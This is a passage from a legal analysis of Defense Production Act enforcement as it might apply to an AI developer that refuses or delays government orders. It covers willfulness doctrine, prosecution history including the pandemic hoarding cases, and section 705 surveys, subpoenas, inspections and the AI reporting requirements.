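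Tax law is more lenient. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot had stopped filing returns because he believed, among other things, that wages were not income. The Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the tax code was a defense, even if unreasonable. It did not extend that defense to a sincere belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because someone who holds that belief knows what the law requires. The Court added that Cheek could have paid the tax and sued for a refund.

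A developer would ask for the more forgiving tax standard, arguing that DPAS is also technical and easy to misread. In *Bryan* the Court explained that the tax cases adopted that standard to avoid punishing people for innocent mistakes under complicated rules. That risk is smaller here because a valid rated order itself refers to DPAS. A company that receives one can hardly claim that it didn't know it had legal duties, though it could still claim that it misunderstood them.

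*United States v. Murdock* (1933) helps the company more when the government demands information. Murdock refused to give a revenue agent details of deductions on his tax returns because he mistakenly believed that the Constitution protected him from having to answer. The Supreme Court still held that the jury should have been able to consider his good faith, because the statute punished only a willful failure to supply information. Section 705(c) has very similar wording.

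Prosecutors would prefer the rule for congressional subpoenas. In *Licavoli v. United States* (1961), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a witness who deliberately failed to appear had acted willfully, even if his lawyer had told him he did not have to go. Under that rule, a company's legal theory would be no defense unless it was correct. *Murdock* is the stronger precedent because it came from the Supreme Court and dealt with nearly the same words, but some judges may disagree.

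### Open refusal, quiet delay and a false report

A company that openly refuses an order on legal advice makes part of the prosecution's case easy, because it has already said that it refused deliberately. Only its belief about the law remains in dispute. If its lawyers concluded in good faith that a DPAS exception allowed it to reject the order, and it explained this in its written rejection, a jury could well find that it did not act willfully.

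To use this defense, the company would have to show that it gave its lawyers all the relevant facts and followed their advice. It would also have to let prosecutors read that advice. If the memo put the odds of winning at 50%, the company could argue under *Bryan* that it thought it might be breaking the law but did not know that it was, though a jury might disregard the distinction. The defense also weakens once a judge has upheld the order, because a company that keeps refusing will find it much harder to claim that it thought the order was invalid.

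The reason for the refusal matters too. A sincere moral objection to autonomous weapons does not show that a developer misunderstood the law. A developer that believes the order violates the First Amendment is in a similar position under *Cheek*. If a court agrees, the order is invalid and there is no crime, but if it disagrees, the developer's good faith may not be a defense.

Quiet delay is harder for the government to detect, but it is also harder for the company to defend if discovered. Prosecutors would need to show that the company could have delivered sooner, that it chose not to and that it knew this was unlawful. In *Bryan*, the filed-off serial numbers helped to prove that the defendant knew he was breaking the law. An instruction to engineers to keep the real schedule out of their emails would be similar evidence against a company.

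The knowledge may also be spread across the company. The engineers might know that June is feasible, the lawyers might know what DPAS requires, and the executive who offers September might know neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to determine what the bank knew by adding together what different employees knew, and to infer willfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Other courts have been wary of combining several employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty one. A developer would be safer if one person saw both the schedule and the legal deadline.

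A false report carries a greater criminal risk than a delay reported truthfully, which is at most a misdemeanor. A company that tells BIS it has no spare computing capacity, knowing that it does, risks a felony charge under the general false-statements law, with up to five years in prison. It also cannot easily claim to have misunderstood the law.

### When officers are exposed

Prosecutors can charge a company, the people who acted for it, or both. An officer who signs an unlawful refusal is the obvious defendant. Under general federal law, someone who orders or helps another person to commit a crime is also guilty of it, and people who agree to commit it can be guilty of conspiracy. Directors who vote to defy an order they know is valid could therefore be prosecuted, even if someone else signs the refusal.

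An executive's job title is not enough for a conviction under the Act, because the Act's crimes require willfulness. In food and drug cases, the Supreme Court has allowed convictions of executives who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even if they did not know about it, but those crimes do not require willfulness. A chief executive who never heard about a delay should have a good defense. One who heard about it, understood that it was unlawful and let it continue would not, particularly as FEMA's rules forbid a person to "permit" a violation by someone else.

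FEMA's rules also forbid anyone to deliver an item that they know, or have reason to believe, someone will use in violation of the Act. A supplier in that position must notify FEMA immediately. If other agencies applied the same rule to computing, a cloud provider might have to stop serving a developer that was using its servers to fill commercial orders ahead of a rated one. The provider would be guilty of a crime only if it acted willfully, but its lawyers would probably advise it not to risk prosecution.

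Ordinary employees face much less risk. The order binds the company, and nothing in section 103 requires an engineer to stay in the job. Read literally, FEMA's ban on "influencing" another person to omit a required act could cover an employee who urges colleagues to refuse the work, but a prosecution on that basis would quickly face a First Amendment challenge.

An officer who faces criminal liability is unlikely to receive a long sentence. If no more specific guideline applies, the federal sentencing guidelines start a first offender on a Class A misdemeanor at zero to six months, and the judge can choose probation. The guidelines are only advisory, though, and a judge might punish a highly publicized refusal during a war more harshly than a late shipment of machine parts.

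Even a small chance of prison can change a company's decision, because its shareholders cannot take on that risk for its executives. Insurance and company money can cover legal fees, and sometimes a fine. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, a company may cover an officer's criminal fine only if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. That is difficult to show after a conviction for a willful offense. The board may reasonably conclude that the company can bear the consequences of refusing, while the executive who has to sign the refusal letter concludes that the personal risk is too high. The executive then needs a separate lawyer.

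## How often anyone has been prosecuted

Since 2020, federal prosecutors have charged at least 16 people and companies with crimes under the Act, and all of the reported cases concerned the hoarding or overpricing of medical supplies. No prosecution of a company for refusing a rated order has become well known in the Act's 76 years, although the early records may contain some.

Prosecutions are hard to count because a headline about "a Defense Production Act prosecution" could refer to any of three crimes. Section 103 covers two very different ones: refusing or misusing a rated or allocation order, and hoarding. Hoarding means accumulating materials that the government has designated as scarce, either beyond reasonable needs or to resell them above prevailing market prices. The third crime, refusing an information demand, falls under section 705.

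### Enforcement during the Korean War

The Act originally controlled prices, wages and consumer credit as well as production, and prosecutors brought criminal cases under those additional controls. In 1953, Judge Murrah of the federal appeals court in Denver wrote an opinion on the appeals of defendants convicted on four counts. Three involved Regulation W, which restricted the credit businesses could offer consumers buying goods such as cars. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case that June, so the convictions may not have survived. The case still disproves a pandemic-era LexBlog post's claim that nobody had faced criminal charges under the Act before COVID-19.

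The government also used civil suits to enforce price controls. In a case before Judge Thornton, it sought damages and an injunction against a company accused of violating a price regulation. In another, which Judge Magruder described on appeal, it sued a sulphur seller in September 1952 for three times the alleged overcharges. Such a suit could cost a company far more than a $10,000 fine, and the government did not have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

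Wage controls had their own administrative penalty. If a company was found to have paid unlawful wages, federal agencies could disregard those wages when calculating its costs for purposes such as taxes. In November 1952, the Wage Stabilization Board accused Grand Central Aircraft, a California company that made and repaired aircraft equipment, of breaking the wage rules. The company sued to stop the proceeding. The wage controls had expired by the time the Supreme Court decided *Allen v. Grand Central Aircraft Co.* (1954), but the Court let the proceeding continue for violations committed before they expired.

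These remedies ended when the titles behind them lapsed in 1953. The National Production Authority, the part of the Commerce Department that ran priorities and allocations during the war, is more relevant to an AI developer. Its orders carried a warning that a willful violation was a crime and that a violator could lose the right to make or receive further deliveries of controlled materials. An order imposing this loss is called a suspension order.

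Suspension orders date from the Second World War, when courts disagreed about whether they were lawful. In *B. Simon Hardware Co. v. Nelson* (1943), a federal trial court in Washington found nothing in the wartime statute that let officials punish a company for past conduct. The Supreme Court upheld a suspension order in *L. P. Steuart & Bro., Inc. v. Bowles* (1944). Officials had restricted the fuel oil that a dealer could receive or deliver for most of 1944 because the dealer had broken rationing rules. The Court agreed that an agency could not invent its own punishments, but held that the government could reasonably direct scarce fuel away from a dealer that had distributed it unlawfully.

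The allocation clause in the present Act uses nearly the same words as the wartime statute, so the government could argue that it still has this power. A suspension order hurts only a company that needs something the government is allocating, and BIS has issued very few allocation orders in recent years. But if the government allocated AI chips, it could try to cut a disobedient developer's share without a jury trial. The developer would respond that the cut was really a punishment, which *Steuart* does not allow.

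The biggest gap in the record is how many suspension orders and criminal cases came from the National Production Authority. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists enforcement case files from the price-control agency's district offices for 1951 to 1953, so a researcher could count that agency's cases. The obvious places to look for the National Production Authority's totals are its own files and the reports of the joint congressional committee that reviewed programs under the Act. Without those totals, the number of companies convicted of breaking a priority or allocation order during the war could be zero or several dozen.

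### Rated orders after 1953

Rated orders continued in large numbers after the war. According to Baker, the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. But the best-known court cases about these orders did not begin with a refusal.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft manufacturer for delivering passenger jets late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer replied that it had put military work first at the government's request, often without a formal order. A federal appeals court held that the Act could protect it from liability even when the request was informal. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under contracts the government placed using the Act tried to recover the money they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court ruled against them. The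 manufacturers in both cases had done what the government wanted, and the disputes were about who should bear the cost.

That is suggestive, but a lack of famous cases does not show that no one was prosecuted. Violating Section 103 is a misdemeanor, so a small supplier could plead guilty before a magistrate judge and pay a fine, leaving a docket entry but no written opinion for a lawyer to find later. The LexBlog post overlooks this when it concludes from the lack of known cases that there has "never" been a prosecution.

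BIS's statement that it went over a decade without a compliance subpoena or inspection is better evidence. It makes a recent prosecution over a rated order unlikely, since investigators would normally want the company's records first. But the statement does not mention prosecutions, and it covers only BIS. The Pentagon and other agencies place most of the orders and could take a complaint to the Justice Department themselves.

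A researcher could get a better count from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, which publishes data on criminal cases going back to 1970. Much of the data identifies the statute charged. Section 103 is now section 4513 of title 50 but used to be section 2073 of that title's appendix, so the researcher would have to search for both numbers to avoid missing most of the Act's history. They would then have to read the charges in each case to separate refusals from hoarding.

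The trade press and defense lawyers would almost certainly have noticed a prosecution of a large company for refusing a military order, so there has probably not been one since 1953. A prosecution of a machine shop for ignoring an order for valves in 1967 could much more easily have gone unnoticed. A prosecution under section 705 could also have been missed, because a company's failure to return a questionnaire would interest few people outside the agency that sent it.

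### The pandemic prosecutions

The Justice Department moved quickly against hoarders in 2020. President Trump invoked the Act for medical supplies on March 18, and Attorney General William Barr created a national task force on hoarding and price gouging. On April 24, federal prosecutors in New York charged Amardeep Singh, a Long Island shop owner. Law360's *The 1st COVID-19 Prosecutions Under Defense Production Act* reported that the charges were under sections 102 and 103.

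Postal inspectors had seized 23 pallets of goods from Singh's shop and warehouse, including more than 100,000 face masks and 500,000 pairs of gloves. The Justice Department's *Long Island Man Agrees to Donate Personal Protective Equipment* called him the first person in the nation charged with violating the Act, but he was the first only during the pandemic. *United States v. Singh* ended without a conviction. Singh signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put off a case and normally drop it if the defendant complies. He agreed to donate protective equipment worth more than $450,000 and, Newsday reported, to commit no crimes for 24 months.

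At least eight of the 16 defendants pleaded guilty to violating the Act or conspiring to do so. Two were brothers who owned a toy company. They bought masks from China for as little as 18 cents each and sold more than 1.2 million of them for $1.65 each to buyers including the State of Oklahoma. They agreed to pay Oklahoma $1 million in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Long Island Businessmen Plead Guilty to Hoarding and Price-Gouging*. The law firm Proskauer (2021) reported that another defendant who pleaded guilty, a Santa Monica woman, had started accumulating masks in February 2020.

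Prosecutors also charged an Arizona businessman and a California lawyer with conspiring to price-gouge. Proskauer (2020) described charges against a Georgia businessman who had allegedly overcharged thousands of customers. HPY Law's *Price Gouging During the COVID-19 Pandemic Leads to Civil and Criminal Actions* (2020) covered a man accused of trying to sell New York City $45 million of equipment he did not have.

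The known sentences under the Act come from two sets of cases. One set is from New Jersey, where two companies, Milk & Honey Ventures and TSC Agency, admitted overcharging a grocery chain for masks, apparently in the same deal. The Justice Department's *Brooklyn Company Sentenced for Price Gouging KN95 Masks During COVID-19 Pandemic* gives Milk & Honey's sentence, and Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, records TSC's.

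In Massachusetts, the distributor JDM Supply and the manufacturer Advoque Safeguard sold a hospital about 850,000 masks that they falsely presented as approved N95 respirators. The Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced for Misbranding and Conspiring to Price Gouge N95 Masks* (2025) describes the case against JDM's owners. The department's *California Company and Three Employees Sentenced* covers Advoque, which was convicted under food and drug law.

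| Defendant | Crime | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Milk & Honey Ventures | Price gouging under the Act | 1 year of probation, $314,165 fine |
| TSC Agency | Price gouging under the Act | 1 year of probation, $67,668 fine |
| JDM's two owners, each | Conspiracy to price-gouge under the Act, and misbranding | 1 year of probation, $9,500 fine |
| A third man in the JDM investigation | Conspiracy to price-gouge under the Act | Time served, $3,000 fine |
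| Advoque Safeguard | Conspiracy to sell misbranded masks | 1 year of probation, $700,000 fine |
| Advoque's three owners and managers, each | Misbranding | 6 months or 1 year of probation, $100,000 fine |

Both companies in the New Jersey cases paid more than the Act's own $10,000 limit. Milk & Honey's fine also exceeded the general $200,000 limit for a company, so the court must have used the rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss. The Justice Department's *Brooklyn Company Admits Price Gouging KN95 Masks During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) had cited that rule in stating the maximum fine. Federal prosecutors in New York, by contrast, had put the maximum at $10,000 for each of the toy company's owners.

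The Milk & Honey sentence is the best evidence so far that courts will impose fines above $10,000 under section 103. It is not a binding precedent, because the company pleaded guilty and no appeals court considered the fine. The gain was also easy to calculate, which is rarely true when a company refuses an order. Milk & Honey and a partner sold 100,000 masks at $5.25 each, a markup of more than 400%, so together they made at least $420,000.

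One defendant, an Illinois medical-supply dealer, took his case to trial. He had bought nearly 80,000 N95 masks and sold thousands of them at markups of up to 367%. A magistrate judge rejected his argument that the hoarding provision was too vague to be constitutional, the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) reported. The court found him guilty in June 2023. Three months later, it set the verdict aside at his request because nobody had told him of his right to a trial before a district judge. Prosecutors did not oppose the request, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Guilty verdict tossed in pandemic price-gouging case* (2023), and he pleaded not guilty again.

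These cases are a poor guide to what would happen to a company that refuses to produce something. Prosecutors can prove most of a hoarding case with invoices for the goods. They do not have to show that an order was valid, that the company could have filled it or that none of the DPAS grounds for rejection applied. A mask reseller also cannot easily claim to have acted on principle. An AI developer that refused an order for a military model would raise all of these issues, and it would have the money to contest each one.

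If the President designated advanced chips as scarce, an AI developer that accumulated more than it reasonably needed might violate section 102's ban on hoarding, even if it had never received an order. "Reasonable" would be very hard to define for companies that buy as many chips as they can get, and the pandemic cases provide almost no guidance.

### The orders to General Motors and 3M

The 2020 orders involving General Motors and 3M are a closer comparison because each directed officials to make a named company supply something. On March 27, President Trump ordered the Health and Human Services Secretary to require General Motors to accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. He complained that the company was wasting time, although it was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer, at an Indiana plant. On April 8, the department announced a $489.4 million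 rated contract for 30,000 ventilators, and General Motors finished delivering them around the end of August.

The order involving 3M followed on April 2. Baker recounts that it told officials to use "any and all authority available" under the Act to acquire N95 masks from the company. 3M was willing to sell masks to the government but objected to a separate request that it stop exporting US-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M said that stopping these exports would have humanitarian consequences and could lead other countries to retaliate. Four days later, the two sides announced a deal. 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mostly from its factories in China, and could keep exporting to Canada and Latin America.

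Neither company was prosecuted or faced a court order. 3M's experience suggests that a company can publicly object to part of what the government wants and still get a settlement, at least if it can offer something else of value. 3M could find more masks abroad, which solved the government's problem without ending the exports. An AI developer that objects to autonomous weapons may have nothing similar to offer, because the use it wants to prevent could be the one the Pentagon is asking for.

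### Why there are so few cases

The simplest explanation for the absence of prosecutions is that companies comply, because most suppliers want the work. If that is the whole explanation, the absence should give an AI developer little reassurance. Estimating the chance of prosecution after a refusal requires knowing how many companies have willfully refused, and the number of rated orders is almost no evidence of that. A hundred flat refusals of valid orders without a single charge would suggest the risk is low, but two or three would be too few to support much of a conclusion.

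Rejection letters and notices of delay would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppliers normally send them to the customer, which may be another contractor, so a single agency may not have them all. Even a sample from a few of the largest defense contractors would show whether suppliers often reject orders for reasons that DPAS does not allow.

Agencies may also settle disputes before considering prosecution. An agency that needs a part by June gains little from a conviction two years later. The 3M deal fits this explanation, and BIS's files on requests for special priorities assistance would be a good way to test it. If many of those requests began with a flat refusal and ended with a revised date or price, negotiation would explain much of the lack of prosecutions. That would reassure a developer with a practical objection more than one that would refuse any version of the order.

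The pandemic cases show that prosecutors sometimes prefer other charges. Agents arrested a Staten Island shop owner for violating the Act, but he pleaded guilty to mail fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Staten Island Business Owner Pleads Guilty to Mail Fraud*. In Mississippi, the Justice Department charged a businessman with conspiracies to commit fraud and to hoard. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States by overcharging the Department of Veterans Affairs, and a judge sentenced him to 60 months, five times the maximum for a single count under the Act. Bloomberg Law's *Man Convicted of Hiking Covid Mask Prices Gets Sentence Tossed* (2024) reported that an appeals court threw out that sentence because the judge had undervalued the masks.

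This explanation does not work for a company that openly refuses. Such a company has deceived nobody, so prosecutors would have little to charge apart from the violation itself and perhaps a conspiracy to commit it. The explanation works better for slow-walking, because prosecutors can charge a company that lies about its schedule with making false statements, and that case may be easier to win. Charging records could test the explanation by showing whether prosecutors often investigated suppliers over rated orders and then charged them with fraud.

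The government might also fear losing. A company with good lawyers could persuade an appeals court to read Title I narrowly, and the ruling could then affect the Pentagon's routine orders too. In 2020, that fear did not stop the Justice Department from using the hoarding provision, which Bloomberg Government's *Feds Seize PPE Using Unlitigated Hoarding Statute* described as "virtually unlitigated". But prosecutors were mostly charging small resellers during a public emergency, and they risked losing only a provision that the government hardly ever used.

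Direct evidence of this fear would be in internal memos that outsiders rarely see, such as one in which the Justice Department declined an agency's referral because of the legal risk. A more visible sign would be a pattern of agencies withdrawing orders after companies threatened to sue.

Compliance and negotiation are probably enough to explain the record for ordinary suppliers. The government might more plausibly fear a test case against an AI developer, because the legal questions are new and the developer could afford to appeal. That fear is not reliable protection, though. The Attorney General would decide whether to prosecute, and the Justice Department showed during the pandemic that it can bring charges under an almost untested part of the Act within weeks when the President has made the issue a priority.

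## Surveys, subpoenas and inspections

An AI developer is far more likely to receive a survey under the Act than to be indicted under it. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that 28,000 businesses a year would have to answer its industrial base surveys, at 8 to 14 hours each. Answering is mandatory. Before a company that ignores a survey can be held in contempt of court, BIS normally has to serve a subpoena, and a judge then has to order the company to obey it. Those steps give a reluctant company time but do not protect it from prosecution, because willfully ignoring the survey is already a crime.

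### What section 705 lets the government demand

Section 705(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, lets the President require reports and records from "any person", carry out inspections and take sworn testimony when he judges it "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power extends to studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

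The power to require reports goes further than the power to demand documents, because the company has to write something new. BIS could ask a developer to list the training runs it plans for the next six months, even if no such list exists.

If a regulation under the Act requires companies to keep certain records, a company that willfully deletes them breaks the law even if no one has asked to see them. Holders of rated orders must already keep certain records, but no regulation under the Act appears to require AI developers to keep training logs.

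Inspections can cover "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", which on its face includes servers.

A witness under subpoena has the right to a lawyer and to make a record of the testimony. Until 1970, section 705 also gave immunity to individuals who had to testify after claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. Congress repealed that clause, and a general federal statute now governs immunity. An engineer can still refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but the company cannot, because the Supreme Court has never extended the privilege to corporations.

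Subsection (b) lets a company keep its original records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy, or if the two sides agree in writing on what the records contain. This was a useful protection for a factory's ledgers in 1950, but it protects digital files much less because a copy is as good as the original.

### The two preconditions and the confidentiality rule

Congress required the President to issue regulations that set two conditions on the use of section 705. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also confirm that adequate and authoritative data are not available from a federal or other responsible agency.

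BIS's regulations on surveys, part 702 of title 15, leave it to BIS staff to check both conditions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, also reviews surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but BIS has a standing approval that lets it issue many of them quickly. Part 702 does not require BIS to show a company how it satisfied either condition. In practice, a company would have to raise the issue in court after the government asked a judge to enforce a subpoena.

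Despite the condition on existing data, a survey may ask for information identical to what another agency holds if that information is not available to BIS, as BIS explained in its 2015 rule creating part 702. Some leading developers already share models and test results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also in the Commerce Department. A developer could reasonably tell BIS to ask the center for those results first, but that would eliminate only a few of the survey's questions.

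Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing a company's answers if the government deems them confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. BIS treats every survey response as confidential. The Under Secretary who runs BIS holds the President's power to lift this protection by delegation, so the official who collects the information also decides whether to release it.

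The rule restricts disclosure but does not mention use, which is a serious gap for a developer worried about what the government will do with its answers. Nothing in subsection (d) would stop officials from using what a developer reports about its spare computing capacity to draft a rated order for that capacity. Other agencies may see the answers too. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, a paragraph added in 1953 barred anyone from disclosing unpublished price-control data "to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining sentence does not mention other agencies. Since BIS conducts many surveys at the request of the Pentagon and other departments, a developer should assume that the requesting agency will learn a good deal from the results.

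### How BIS runs a survey

The survey of additive manufacturing that the Pentagon and BIS announced in November 2026 illustrates the ordinary process. BIS and the agency that wants the study choose recipients likely to have relevant information, in this case about 500 manufacturing entities. Under the 2015 rule, BIS can survey a supplier of raw materials several transactions removed from the product, so a company that sells metal powder could be included even if it has never owned a 3D printer. Universities and nonprofits can also receive surveys.

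Each recipient gets a letter that explains the survey's purpose and sets a deadline. The company answers through an electronic system, usually with details of its finances, customers, suppliers, employment and research. A company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct.

Under the regulations reproduced on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, BIS treats a response as noncompliant if it gives only totals when the agency asked for specific figures. A company must answer even if it has a nondisclosure agreement with a customer, because the duty to answer overrides private contracts. BIS can exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, has existed for less than a year or closed more than 12 months ago. It can also exempt a company if answering would be impractical or take far too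 long. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks, though a company can ask for several. The original deadline applies until BIS grants the request.

In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to be more relaxed. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for two semiconductor surveys gave companies 30 days to respond and estimated the work at 12 to 16 hours. BIS encouraged companies that were running out of time to send an incomplete response, so that it had a record of their work and could help with the rest. It said that returning a first attempt with required changes and a new deadline was normal. Estimates were often acceptable, and companies that lacked data did not have to request it from their suppliers.

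Most companies have little reason to resist on these terms. BIS proposed a separate mandatory collection of information on copper in February 2026, and its Federal Register notice estimated a total cost of $396,000 for 500 respondents. That is about $800 each, roughly what an expensive lawyer charges for an hour.

### What happens when a company does not answer

Under part 702, if a company does not answer a survey, BIS may subpoena the information. If the company disobeys the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court where the company is located or does business to order compliance. Section 705 contains no civil fine for missing the survey deadline, although the February notice on copper refers to "criminal and civil penalties" for willful violations. The civil remedy is the court order, and a company faces a civil financial penalty only if it disobeys that order and is held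 in contempt.

Section 705(c) makes it a crime to willfully fail to do what the section or its regulations require, and part 702 requires a complete answer by the deadline. A company that receives and understands the letter but deliberately lets the deadline pass without answering has committed the offense at that point, even if there has been no subpoena and no judge is involved. Section 706, which allows injunctions against other violations, might also let the Justice Department ask a judge to enforce the survey directly. But BIS's regulations describe enforcement by subpoena, and a court would probably want to know why the government had not used one.

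It is unclear how often BIS has issued a subpoena over a survey. It has conducted more than 150 surveys since 1986, and its advice to recipients about deadlines and corrections does not mention subpoenas. Its statement that it had issued no compliance subpoena in over a decade does not cover the surveys. No subpoena, referral to prosecutors or conviction over an unanswered survey appears to be public. BIS could release the number of subpoenas it has issued under section 702.5, and a researcher could request that number under the Freedom of Information Act.

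If the number is close to zero, the most likely reason is that companies respond to reminders. BIS received only two public comments when it proposed part 702 in 2015. One digressed into insurance law and the other discussed whether the Act was outdated. Neither came from a company complaining that BIS had forced it to answer.

### How courts review a subpoena

Companies rarely defeat an agency's subpoena outright. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, decided in 1950, seven months before Congress passed the Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and later demanded detailed reports on how they were complying. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' objections, including that the demand was an unreasonable search. It held that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not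 too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. This is true even if the agency is acting on "nothing more than official curiosity" about whether a corporation is obeying the law.

*Morton Salt* fits industrial base surveys well because it also concerned reports that the companies had to write. But the Court said that an investigation can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its proper subject, that it exceeds the agency's power, and an AI developer could invoke that limit.

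*Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943) makes it difficult for a developer to resist a subpoena by arguing that the Act does not cover its models. In that case, a shoe manufacturer with government contracts refused to hand over payroll records from plants that it said the contracts did not cover. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have enforced the subpoena without first deciding whether the company was right. An agency can usually collect the facts it needs to determine whether a law applies. A judge would probably enforce a BIS subpoena seeking to establish whether AI models matter to the defense industrial base.

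A developer's best objection may be that the demand has an improper purpose. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a case about a tax summons, the Supreme Court required the government to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the information was relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have the information and that it had followed the required steps. The Court added that a judge should not enforce a summons issued to harass someone or to pressure them to settle a different dispute. Suppose the Pentagon's contract talks with a developer collapsed on a Friday and BIS demanded the developer's internal records the next Monday, without contacting any competitors. The timing would help the developer a great deal, but the developer would still need specific facts that suggest bad faith, since courts presume that officials act properly. A survey sent to every leading developer would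 be much harder to attack.

These cases involved other statutes. No recent appellate decision appears to have reviewed a section 705 subpoena. Any older ones most likely date from the Korean War, when the Office of Price Stabilization collected information under section 705. A judge today would probably start with *Morton Salt* and *Powell*, then check whether BIS had met section 705's own two conditions.

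A more technical defense comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally bars the government from penalizing someone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid OMB control number. The requirement covers identical questions to ten or more people, and OMB's rules presume that it also covers questions to most of an industry, even one with fewer than ten members. BIS therefore could not avoid it on the ground that only six companies build the most advanced models. But questions to a single developer might not need a number, and a subpoena in an investigation of that developer would not need one.

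The timing of an objection also matters. In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court indicated that a person who appears in response to a tax summons and objects in good faith does not commit the crime of neglecting to obey it. A developer could ask for the same treatment under section 705(c). Its position is weaker with a survey, because part 702 offers no hearing at which to appear and object. The safest substitute is to write to BIS before the deadline, answering the questions the developer accepts and explaining its legal objection to the others.

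### When an inspection needs a warrant

A company has much stronger rights when officials want to enter its premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal safety inspector asked to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. Like section 705, the workplace safety statute authorized inspections without mentioning warrants. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled the owner to insist on a warrant.

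The Court also made the warrant fairly easy to get. Without evidence of a crime, an agency can still get one by showing either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. BIS could satisfy a judge by explaining that it was inspecting every data center above a certain size, but it would have trouble justifying an inspection of a single data center because its owner had criticized the Pentagon.

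Some industries have such a long history of close regulation that inspectors may not need a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although governments have regulated them for centuries. After that decision, it would be hard for the government to argue that AI development qualifies.

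A company that politely turns away inspectors who have no warrant should therefore be safe from punishment. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse. To deal with such refusals, the DPAS rules let Commerce apply for an inspection warrant without telling the company. A company that turns officials away once they have a warrant could be punished.

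Section 705 itself contains another obstacle. When a person disobeys a subpoena, its court enforcement clause lets a judge order that person to testify, produce documents or both, but it does not mention opening premises. To enter a building over the owner's objection, the government would need a warrant or an injunction under section 706.

### Model weights, training records and a data center

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Section 705 clearly allows the government to ask questions about the weights, such as who holds them and how the developer protects them. The government's authority to demand the weights themselves is much more doubtful. It could argue that they are records or property and that it needs them to test the model's reliability. The developer would answer that section 705 is for collecting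 information, while a copy of the weights gives the government a working product it would otherwise have to buy.

The developer has the better argument, at least when a narrower demand would be enough. Officials could learn most of what they need by testing the model on the developer's own servers. The Supreme Court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them. That case concerned pesticide data that companies had submitted to a regulator, and its reasoning should apply more strongly to a model file worth billions of dollars. But the developer might only be entitled to compensation, and the government could still get the copy.

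The government would have an easier time getting training records. Lists of data sources, logs of training runs and results of safety tests are ordinary business records, and they bear on whether a model is reliable enough for defense work. The developer's realistic objection is to the volume of records requested. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that a burden is excessive if compliance threatens to seriously disrupt a company's normal operations. Few companies can show that, but judges often encourage the two sides to narrow a broad request. A developer with petabytes of logs could probably negotiate to hand over only a sample. If the records contain customers' conversations with a model, the government might need a warrant for some of those conversations under the Stored Communications Act.

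BIS would rarely need to inspect a data center, because it can ask how many chips are in the building, who owns them and how much power the building uses. An inspection becomes useful when officials think the answers are false. Who owns the building then matters, because many developers rent their computing. A landlord can let inspectors into the corridors and the power room, but generally cannot consent to a search of equipment that a tenant controls. BIS can also send the survey to the cloud provider. The provider might then report how much capacity the developer has rented before the developer has a chance to object, and the confidentiality clause in their contract would not prevent the disclosure.

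### The AI reporting requirements of 2023 to 2025

The government has already used section 705 on AI developers. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require two kinds of report. One was for developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These developers had to report their training plans, who possessed the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The other required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

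BIS sent a mandatory survey to selected companies on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. It did not need a new regulation to do this. When it later described the survey, it did not name the recipients or mention any refusals.

In September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the survey permanent. It would have applied to anyone who planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and to anyone acquiring a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of its maximum, it would take about a month.

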